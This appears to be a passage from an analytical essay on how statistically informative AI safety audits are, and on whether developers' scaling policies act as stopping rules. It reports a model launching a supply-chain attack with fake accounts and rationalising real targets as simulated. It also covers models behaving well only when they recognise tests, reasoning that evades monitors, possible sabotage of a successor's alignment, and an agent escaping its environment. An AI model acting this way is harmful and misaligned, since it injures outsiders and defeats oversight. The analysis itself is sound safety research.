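Patra and Jha propose that a result supports a claim only if the claim matches how the researchers collected the data and what their method guarantees. By that standard, the audit example could establish only that serious misconduct appears in at most 2 percent of audits of this kind, on models like these. To conclude H0 from that, a planner has to make three assumptions that an e-value does not test: that the audits cover the situations that matter, that models behave the same way outside the audits, and that the methods will keep working as capabilities grow.

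A planner can calculate how much audits of current models could change the probability of H1. Suppose a low failure rate in these models is 95 percent likely if H0 is true and 80 percent likely if H1 is true, since methods that will fail later may well work now. If the audits proved that the rate was low, the likelihood ratio for H1 would be 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. A planner who started with a 20 percent probability for H1 would end with about 17 percent, and more audits of the same kind could not lower it further. Proof that the rate was high would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and would raise the probability from 20 to 50 percent.

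## Why clean safety results may be weak evidence

AI models pass most of their safety tests. These clean results are weak evidence for the optimistic assumption if models would pass nearly as often when alignment methods were going to fail. In that case, collecting more clean results may not help a planner.

### Information per observation

In the audit example, the running total rises by an average of 0.084 per audit if H1 is true. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each observation carries:

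D = Σ P(x | H1) × ln [P(x | H1)/P(x | H0)]

The sum is over the two possible audit results x, failed and clean. D is how strongly a result favours H1, on average, when H1 is true. It is zero only if the two hypotheses give every result the same probability. Swapping the hypotheses in the formula gives the information per audit when H0 is true, which is 0.051.

With the original boundaries, the total has to travel an average of 2.22 before the test ends under H1. The expected number of audits is therefore about 2.22/D, and audits with half the information take twice as long. When two failure rates are close together, D is roughly

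(gap between the rates)²/(2 × rate × (1 − rate))

so halving the gap makes the test about four times as long.

### A model that recognises the audit

Suppose a misaligned model recognises nine audits in ten and behaves in those as an aligned model would. It fails 2 percent of the audits it recognises and 10 percent of the rest, so its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

The gap between the hypotheses has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 0.8. The next table shows how this affects a test set up with the correct rates, using Wald's approximations and the original boundaries.

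| Audits the model recognises | Failure rate under H1 | Information per audit | Expected audits if H1 is true | Expected audits if H0 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.084 | 26 | 75 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.027 | 83 | 200 |
| 80% | 3.6% | 0.0053 | 420 | 870 |
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.0015 | 1,530 | 2,930 |
| 99% | 2.08% | 0.000016 | 138,000 | 240,000 |

At one audit a month, 1,530 audits would take more than a century, though a laboratory could run that many automated tests in a few days. But the planner would also have to know the failure rate of aligned models very precisely. If that rate is 2.4 percent, not the assumed 2 percent, the total no longer drifts towards keeping a true assumption. Extra audits cannot correct that error, because they all use the same wrong baseline.

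A planner who doesn't know that the model recognises audits will probably keep using the 10 percent figure. If the true rate is 2.8 percent, the total then falls by 0.038 per audit on average, which moves the planner towards keeping the false assumption. Working through the possible series of results gives about an 85 percent chance that the planner keeps it, typically after about 90 audits, even though the planner chose a beta of 1 percent.

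The planner will also be far too confident after the test that H1 is false. Starting from a 20 percent probability for H1, the planner calculates that this probability has dropped to 0.3 percent. The correct figure is about 18 percent, because the test would have ended this way 85 percent of the time under H1 and 94 percent of the time under H0.

If aligned and misaligned models recognise audits equally often, a planner who knows which audits were recognised can discard them and apply the original test to the rest. Under H1, this takes about 260 audits in total instead of 1,530. A developer therefore gains more from measuring recognition reliably than from doubling the number of tests.

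A misaligned model might also behave better than an aligned one when it recognises a test. If it never failed a recognised audit, its overall failure rate would be 1 percent, and each clean audit would be very weak evidence against the optimistic assumption.

### The UK institute's investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a serious incident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had access to the open internet, and its task was a cybersecurity challenge in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people use, which is known as a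 supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) presents AISI's analysis. The team built 100 simulated challenges in which a model could attack an outsider unconnected to its task, and ran eight models through them two to six times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

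| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
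| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the later models' results.

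Looking only at runs in which a model voiced no suspicion of being tested may not remove all the tests it recognised, and it discards a lot of data if the model is usually suspicious. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 percent of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, or the model may have had the information all along without writing it down, so the 2 percent figure is not a safe estimate of how often it could tell it was being tested.

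A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. A model that concludes it is in an alignment test may behave better than it would in use, so the test understates the danger. The test may instead overstate the danger if the model behaves worse because it concludes that its targets are simulated and nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, which makes its 32 percent figure hard to interpret.

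Still, a planner shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said its surroundings were fake. In the original incident, Mythos 5 called a real maintainer fake. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed the model to continue its task. The researchers called this a form of motivated reasoning.

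The investigation also shows that a model can pass a test that only asks it questions and still act unsafely. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added as many as sixteen statements to the model's notes saying that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all sixteen, it continued the attack, or preparations for one, in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs out of 25.

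Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether anyone would be harmed. All this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, and nobody knows how well it applies to other work.

### The rule of three

Even a model that never recognises a test can pass many tests if its failures are rare. Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5 percent once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So n clean tests give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

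| Clean tests in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 53 | 5.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The 53 clean audits that end Wald's test in favour of the optimistic assumption easily rule out a failure rate of 10 percent, but they are compatible with a rate of 2.8 percent. Even a low limit on the failure rate may be too high for a widely used model. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in a thousand, and a model that carries out a million tasks a day would then fail a thousand times a day. If even one failure would be intolerable, testers need about three times as many clean tests as the number of tasks the model will ever perform.

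The rule also assumes that somebody would notice a failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit doubles.

Searching company records is one way to get a very large sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations, a rate of about one in 47,000. The fourth was in a group of transcripts with internet access that this search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

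Four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm, because most of those transcripts presumably contained no such opportunity. The nine failures in AISI's 43 runs come from a setting where a particularly aggressive model did have the opportunity. A planner who wants a failure rate has to count opportunities, and there is no settled way to do that for misconduct in general.

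Claude's review could also have missed something. In one of the four incidents, Anthropic found that its usual monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions, because the model's own reasoning had presented them as legitimate. By contrast, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff discovered the July incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving AISI's systems, and network traffic doesn't depend on how the model explains itself.

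### Many tests that amount to a few

The rule of three applies to independent tests. If Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1 percent, but they consisted of three runs of each of 100 scenarios. If a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the runs count as only 100 tests, and the upper limit is 3 percent. The effective number of tests may be smaller still, because the scenarios all came from one automated process and each tested for the same kind of attack.

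Statisticians often allow for this with a correlation, r, between any two results. With n tests, the effective number of independent ones is

n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation r between audits is 0.1, 53 audits provide as much evidence as between eight and nine independent ones, and no number of audits can provide more than ten would. An auditor close to that limit needs a different kind of test, because more audits of the same kind will add almost nothing.

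Training can link results even more tightly. If a developer retrains a model each time it fails a test and releases it once it passes, the released model will have passed whether retraining fixed the underlying problem or only stopped it from showing up in that test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complained that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A planner would need results from tests that played no part in training, and the developer's assurance that it had not kept retraining until the model passed those too.

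### Failures that need more capability

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a perfect record in AISI's evaluation, but probably for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or beyond its instructions, while GPT-5.5's mostly described obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past those obstacles, and OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often, in 7 and 32 percent of runs. The attack rate also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues thought growing capability might partly explain both increases, although Astra's belief that its tools were fake complicates the comparison.

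A record like GPT-5.5's is good evidence that the model will not cause this harm but poor evidence about its successors. It is even weaker evidence about failures that no existing model could carry out. If such a failure is the only difference between H1 and H0, both hypotheses predict a 2 percent failure rate today, so D is zero and a test that used these rates would never end. A planner who still expected a 10 percent rate under H1 would accept the optimistic assumption 94 percent of the time, whether or not it was true.

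### METR's doubts about a low estimate of risk

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic supported its claim about undetected misalignment in existing models with four arguments, based on experience with its earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic conceded that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed. If they do, the argument from current tests is much weaker. The argument from earlier models is probably much weaker too, to the extent that Anthropic judged those models by similar tests. A reader who treated the four arguments as independent evidence would therefore be too confident.

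Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's report for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could address the doubt about its methods by showing how often they catch a problem that is known to be there.

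METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Some material that Anthropic withheld from the public lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, so the evidence in the public version was more favorable than what the reviewers saw.

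METR agrees because today's models have limited capabilities. Those limits make the models safer whether or not alignment methods will work later, so they are not evidence for the optimistic assumption (H0). METR's reason also gets weaker as models become more capable.

### What good behaviour so far shows

AI researchers who accept all these cautions still disagree about how much the record should count. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger argued that developers had mostly not yet faced the problems expected to make alignment hard. One is that people will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. In November 2025 people could still read what a model had done and tell whether it was wrong, so they knew what to train it to do instead. Another is that models may learn to hide bad intentions. The misaligned behaviour seen by then was easy to catch, because models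 wrote their intentions in their reasoning and researchers could readily elicit the behaviour in staged scenarios. Hubinger expected more capable models to hide misalignment better.

The commenter whose plan Hubinger called the main hope read the record differently. Older theories of AI danger predicted that intelligent machines would be ruthless optimisers and would surpass human ability within minutes. Instead, progress has been smooth and the models behave in recognisably human ways, which the commenter thought should count against those theories. Smooth progress also gives developers many chances to fail, survive and correct the next model, much as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge.

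Much of this disagreement comes from different versions of H1. Suppose two planners both start with a 20 percent probability that the methods will fail. Under one version of H1, signs of serious trouble should have appeared by now, and the probability of the good record so far is 20 percent. Under the other, trouble begins only with much more capable models, and the probability of the record is 90 percent, the same as under H0. A planner who put 18 of the 20 percentage points on early trouble and 2 on late trouble should now think failure is about 7 percent likely, while one who split them the other way should still think it is about 19 percent likely.

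The second planner's theory places the danger in the future. Critics could fairly call this a way of protecting the theory from refutation if the planner had revised it after seeing the record, but Hubinger had already described the danger from training on long real-world tasks in 2019 and named it as the chief concern early in 2024. The clean results don't support the theory either, because it predicts the same results as H0. Its probability still rests almost entirely on the original arguments for it.

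They also disagreed about whether the gap between successive models will stay small enough for one to help align the next. Hubinger expected the gap to widen because capabilities grow exponentially. Another commenter replied that progress looked linear on benchmark scales, with a roughly constant gap, and that an exponential measure becomes linear if one takes its logarithm. Hubinger pointed to revenue and the length of tasks models could complete, both of which had grown exponentially. None of these scales directly measures how hard it is to supervise a more capable model, so comparing them doesn't settle much of the disagreement.

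Hubinger worried more that a misaligned model could do lasting damage even if it couldn't seize power itself. Developers will probably use it to help design and align the next model, and it could align that successor to its own aims. The bridge comparison would then fail, because the engineers would be taking a flawed bridge's advice on how to build another. The commenter thought developers would have time to examine such a model using its trusted predecessor, and expected sabotage to leave traces in its reasoning or internal workings. AISI tested four models for this kind of behaviour and found no confirmed sabotage of research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This is evidence against clumsy sabotage by current models, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that later models might sabotage research skilfully.

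The events of 2026 fit neither reading perfectly. Mythos 5's actions were easy to recognise as wrong once people looked at them, as Hubinger had found of earlier cases, but its stated reasoning often made them seem acceptable. AISI suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks, and did not find evidence of a hidden long-term aim. These events are evidence that reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable check than it was in 2025, which makes it somewhat more plausible that problems will emerge late.

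### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

Several kinds of evidence could do better than another round of ordinary audits.

Developers can test their audits on models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose an audit catches 19 out of 20 such models and wrongly fails 2 percent of sound ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.98, or 0.051, which makes it as strong as about 35 clean audits in the original example. If H1 meant that a model has a flaw of this sort, one clean result would lower the probability of H1 from 20 percent to just over 1 percent. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. If the audit catches only half of the accidental flaws, the same result lowers the probability only to about 11 percent.

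Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of the problems caused by models recognizing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. That is far below the rates in AISI's simulated challenges, although the tasks also differed. Each incident in real use, or test closely modeled on real work, should therefore provide more information. But failures in real use also cause real harm, so developers would have to look for small failures in places where they can undo the damage.

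Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, which may reveal deception that its answers and written reasoning conceal. The commenter cited cases where probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, had detected deception in models that researchers had trained to deceive. If probes also detected deception that arose without such training, a clean result would be informative even when the model recognised the test. As with audits, their performance on planted deception is only a guide to how well they would detect the natural kind.

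Planners need trends to learn about models that do not exist yet. They could compare failure rates across several generations in situations where each model has the same opportunity to fail and is equally unlikely to recognise a test. If the methods will keep working, the rate should stay flat or fall as capability grows. A rising rate would be evidence for H1 long before any single model failed badly. AISI's table suggests a rise between some models and shows a fall between others, but neither test recognition nor practical obstacles stayed constant.

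Experiments on supervision bear most directly on the main hope. Researchers can have people and a weaker AI oversee a stronger one on problems where experts already know the answers, then check whether the overseers reached them. The commenter thought early results of this sort were very encouraging. Another reader objected that the people in those experiments were still better than the AI at some things, which will not be true of an AI that is better at everything. A more informative experiment would remove that advantage, for example by using overseers who have no skill that the stronger model lacks. If supervision still worked, and kept working as the gap between overseer and model widened, that would be hard to explain under H1, while results that got steadily worse as the gap widened would be hard to explain under H0.

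## Who applies the rule, and whether they follow it

A stopping rule only helps if someone acts on it. By the time the evidence crosses a boundary, the people in charge may have spent years on the plan, and they can usually think of a reason to wait for one more result.

### Why not wait a little longer?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged scientific research programmes by their record over time. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away bad results. But Lakatos conceded that a degenerating programme can recover, and he never said when scientists must give one up.

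Paul Feyerabend took up this point in "Consolations for the Specialist", his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He argued that such a standard has no practical force without a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. He also asked why scientists who are allowed to wait for a recovery shouldn't wait a little longer.

Optimists about alignment can put off a verdict by saying that the next training method will fix the problem, and pessimists can do the same by saying that the trouble will start with the next generation of models.

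Wald's test is certain to end eventually, but it has no deadline. Statisticians therefore truncate it by fixing a final observation and a default decision to use if the test is still undecided by then. The next table shows the effect of truncation on the audit example, with the original boundaries and one audit a month.

| Last audit | If the test is still undecided | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
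| 60 | Keep the assumption | 4.9% | 16% |
| 60 | Drop it | 66% | 0.4% |
| 60 | Drop it if three or more audits have failed | 13% | 5% |
| 120 | Keep the assumption | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 120 | Drop it | 17% | 0.9% |
| None | – | 5.8% | 1.0% |

With a five-year limit, a large share of cases end in the default decision, because after 60 audits the test is still undecided 61 percent of the time if H0 is true and 16 percent if H1 is true. A ten-year limit affects the error rates much less, but people could then rely on a false assumption for as long as ten years.

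The third row uses the K/(K + M) rule because no more evidence comes after the last audit. If M is 10K, the planner should drop the assumption once the probability of H1 reaches 9.1 percent. If that probability starts at 20 percent, it is about 4 percent after two failures in 60 audits and about 20 percent after three. So the planner should drop the assumption after three failures but not after two.

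This gives Lakatos's standard the force that Feyerabend found missing, but it adds errors at a known rate. It doesn't fully answer his question, because if audits are cheap and nothing bad happens between them, a planner who is undecided at the sixtieth audit will often do better by ordering a sixty-first. (Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this problem, because the regulator never has reason to abandon it partway.) A deadline makes sense if the situation changes on that date, for example because a system that can't be recalled will launch, or if waiting is dangerous. It also makes sense for planners who don't trust themselves to stop later.

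Lakatos replied in 1971 that scientists may rationally stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record and the risk they are taking. His argument, like Socrates' in the *Meno*, is more persuasive for alignment research than for deploying a powerful system, where other people share the risk.

### Do people quit on time?

Barry Staw's "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy" (1976) reports the classic experiment on continuing to invest in a failing choice. He asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Some of them first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. They then saw several years of results, in which the chosen division did either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The other students made only the second decision, after reading that a previous officer had made the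 first.

Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, compared with about $9.4 million from students who saw the same results but had not made the original choice. The division's prospects were the same in both cases, so the difference came from having made that choice. Staw called this escalation of commitment and thought people were trying to justify their earlier decisions.

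The students in Staw's experiment were spending imaginary money, and other studies have not always found the effect. J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek (1993) ran seven comparisons with 365 people, including three replications of Staw's experiment, and found little evidence of the effect.

Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after replacing senior managers. This may be because newcomers find it easier to admit a predecessor's mistakes, although a bank in trouble may also replace its managers for other reasons.

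Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) ran laboratory tests of ways to reduce escalation. One that worked was setting a minimum target beforehand and changing policy if the project missed it, which is a simple stopping rule. Another was judging managers by how they made decisions instead of by how the decisions turned out. This matters because even a good stopping rule will sometimes lead planners to drop a true assumption, and they will be reluctant to follow the rule if they expect to be blamed for that.

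In *Heads or Tails* (first circulated in 2016), the economist Steven Levitt reports on an experiment in which people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, could toss a virtual coin on a website to settle it. They tossed it more than 20,000 times in a year. Nobody had to follow the result, but people who got heads, which meant "change", were about 25 percent more likely to report making the change than people who got tails.

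Because the coin toss was random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Among people facing important decisions, those whose toss came up "change" were happier six months later. This suggests that people who are close to quitting have, on average, already waited too long.

The participants were volunteers, many of them readers of Levitt's popular books, and the results depend on self-reports. People who were pleased with a change may also have been more willing to answer the later survey. The finding covers only people undecided enough to consult a coin, so it doesn't show that people in general should quit more often.

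Neither line of research is about AI companies. If anything, a developer has more reason to delay than Levitt's volunteers did. The volunteers bore most of the consequences of not making a change, whereas much of the harm from keeping a false assumption about alignment would fall on people outside the company.

### Committees that can see the data

Clinical trials deal with this problem by having people who don't run the study judge whether it should continue. A large trial typically has a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the treatment. The committee sees how each group of patients is doing, while the investigators and the company paying for the trial normally don't. It then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The company makes the final decision, but would find it awkward to ignore a committee that says patients are being harmed.

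The secrecy protects the evidence as well as the decision. If investigators knew one treatment was ahead, they might stop enrolling certain patients or judge ambiguous symptoms differently.

Committees treat statistical boundaries as guidelines. They may stop a trial before it reaches a boundary, because of an unexpected side effect or because another trial has settled the question, and they may let a trial continue after it crosses one. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, patients taking clofibrate at first died less often than those taking a placebo, and the difference was significant at the usual 5 percent level more than once. The committee knew that repeated looks at the data produce false alarms, and it let the trial continue. By the end, mortality in the two groups was almost the same.

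Something similar happened in AML12, a British leukaemia trial. Early results showed a very large benefit from five courses of chemotherapy rather than four. Keith Wheatley and David Clayton reported in 2003 that the committee thought the effect was too large to be plausible and kept the trial going, and that the benefit later disappeared. In effect, the committee used a prior that the formal stopping boundary had left out.

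This kind of discretion is useful when the people using it have nothing to gain from either answer. The same reasoning from a developer ("this result is too bad to be true") would be harder to trust, even if it were sometimes correct.

Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the treatment's benefit. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The relative risks in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the others. So if the other trials showed a treatment cutting deaths by 20 percent, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43 percent. Other statisticians objected that this comparison selects trials because their results were extreme, and that the overestimate is small when a trial's stopping boundaries are strict early on and it stops after collecting at least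 half of its planned data.

The audit example has the same bias. A planner who drops the optimistic assumption at the second failure must have seen that failure within twelve audits, so the observed failure rate is at least one in six. Under H1, the true rate is one in ten. Dropping the assumption may well be right, but the planner shouldn't use the observed rate to decide how drastically to respond.

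### Anthropic's thresholds

AI developers have published policies listing the dangerous capabilities they watch for and how they will respond. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in positions where it could do serious damage, and one concerns AI that greatly speeds up research, especially research on AI itself.

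Anthropic will consider the last threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one year, which is not the same as making researchers twice as productive.

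The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final judgment on whether the risks are acceptable. If they want to go ahead largely because competitors would create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is a body of outsiders with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock-market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. It can also ask for an external review of a risk report.

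This gives outsiders some influence, but running development and judging the results are much less separate than in a clinical trial. The people who run development see the results first and decide what they mean, and the same two officers propose changes to the policy.

At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to record and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, examine its models for misalignment and publish risk reports with external review. Crossing the threshold doesn't stop anything. Anthropic's stricter recommendations are for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

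Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with a model past that threshold can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

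### How the policy has changed

Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and several revisions made it less like a stopping rule. The October 2024 version replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The same version lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests.

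The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version dropped that approach. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This is the familiar argument that careless rivals make K larger. It may be true, but Anthropic also said this situation had not yet arisen.

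Critics objected to the change itself as well as to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new version was built around flexibility. Moving a company's boundary harms outsiders who planned around it, even when the new boundary is more sensible.

Some of the later changes are easier to defend. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and corrected the wording. It also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. In July it specified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. The company admitted that the threshold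 had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Banning revisions would be foolish, because no one could have written a perfect threshold in 2023. But a planner who moves a boundary after seeing the evidence loses the error rates the boundary was meant to provide. A planner who raises the upper boundary, for instance, will rely on a false assumption for longer. Developers could reduce the temptation to move a boundary this way by applying each revision only to the next generation of models, or by having people who haven't seen the latest results approve it.

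### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic applied the revised research threshold four months later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's stock-market filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall pace of its research and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

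A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because this one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

There are good reasons to act on expectations. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. As with CUSUM, waiting for evidence to accumulate means relying on the old assumption in the meantime. Anthropic's estimates had also been close to the threshold for months. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. SiliconANGLE noted in August that Anthropic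 was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

The disadvantage of relying on forecasts is that outsiders can't check them as easily as observations. As Zinner points out, Anthropic redacted material from METR's public assessment, including its forecasts for future models, and its filing doesn't specify which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. In this case, the company used its discretion cautiously, by declaring early that a threshold had been met. But it could use the same discretion to decide that it doesn't expect a worrying trend to continue.

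Anthropic has met some of its dated safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of schedule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI research by January 15, 2027. These are deadlines for building safeguards or proposing policies, and neither specifies what would count against the optimistic assumption.

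### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a stopping rule in one respect. At its highest level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves itself, a model reaches this level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The framework treats the first criterion as a leading indicator and the second as a lagging one, so OpenAI can also act before the acceleration is visible. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

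Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024 and revised twice in 2025, defines "critical capability levels." It too leaves the developer to judge whether its own precautions are adequate, through reviews by internal bodies.

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first limit should depend on whether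 people can still monitor what models do.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, much as drug approval does. Without evidence of adequate safeguards, they would have to stop at the limit. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh for an opening proposal, but the limits can move, and nobody yet has the necessary job of deciding when.

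OpenAI has shown that it can stop without such a rule. It said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after a single serious incident, in which an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. It also said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

The next table compares these commitments with a stopping rule, which must specify in advance what evidence would be enough to drop an assumption and what happens next.

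| Commitment | Trigger | Who judges | Response | Is it a stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | Progress at double the earlier pace, observed or expected | Anthropic | More security, monitoring and reporting | No, because nothing stops |
| Anthropic's promise to delay if ahead | A model past the research threshold and a clear lead | Anthropic | Delay until there is a strong safety argument | Partly, but it lapses with the lead |
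| Amodei's promise to stop | Ceasing to believe that safe AI is possible | Anthropic | Stop | No, because it has no threshold |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level (2025) | Named capabilities, such as fivefold faster progress | OpenAI | Halt until safeguards are specified | Yes for capabilities, no for H0 |
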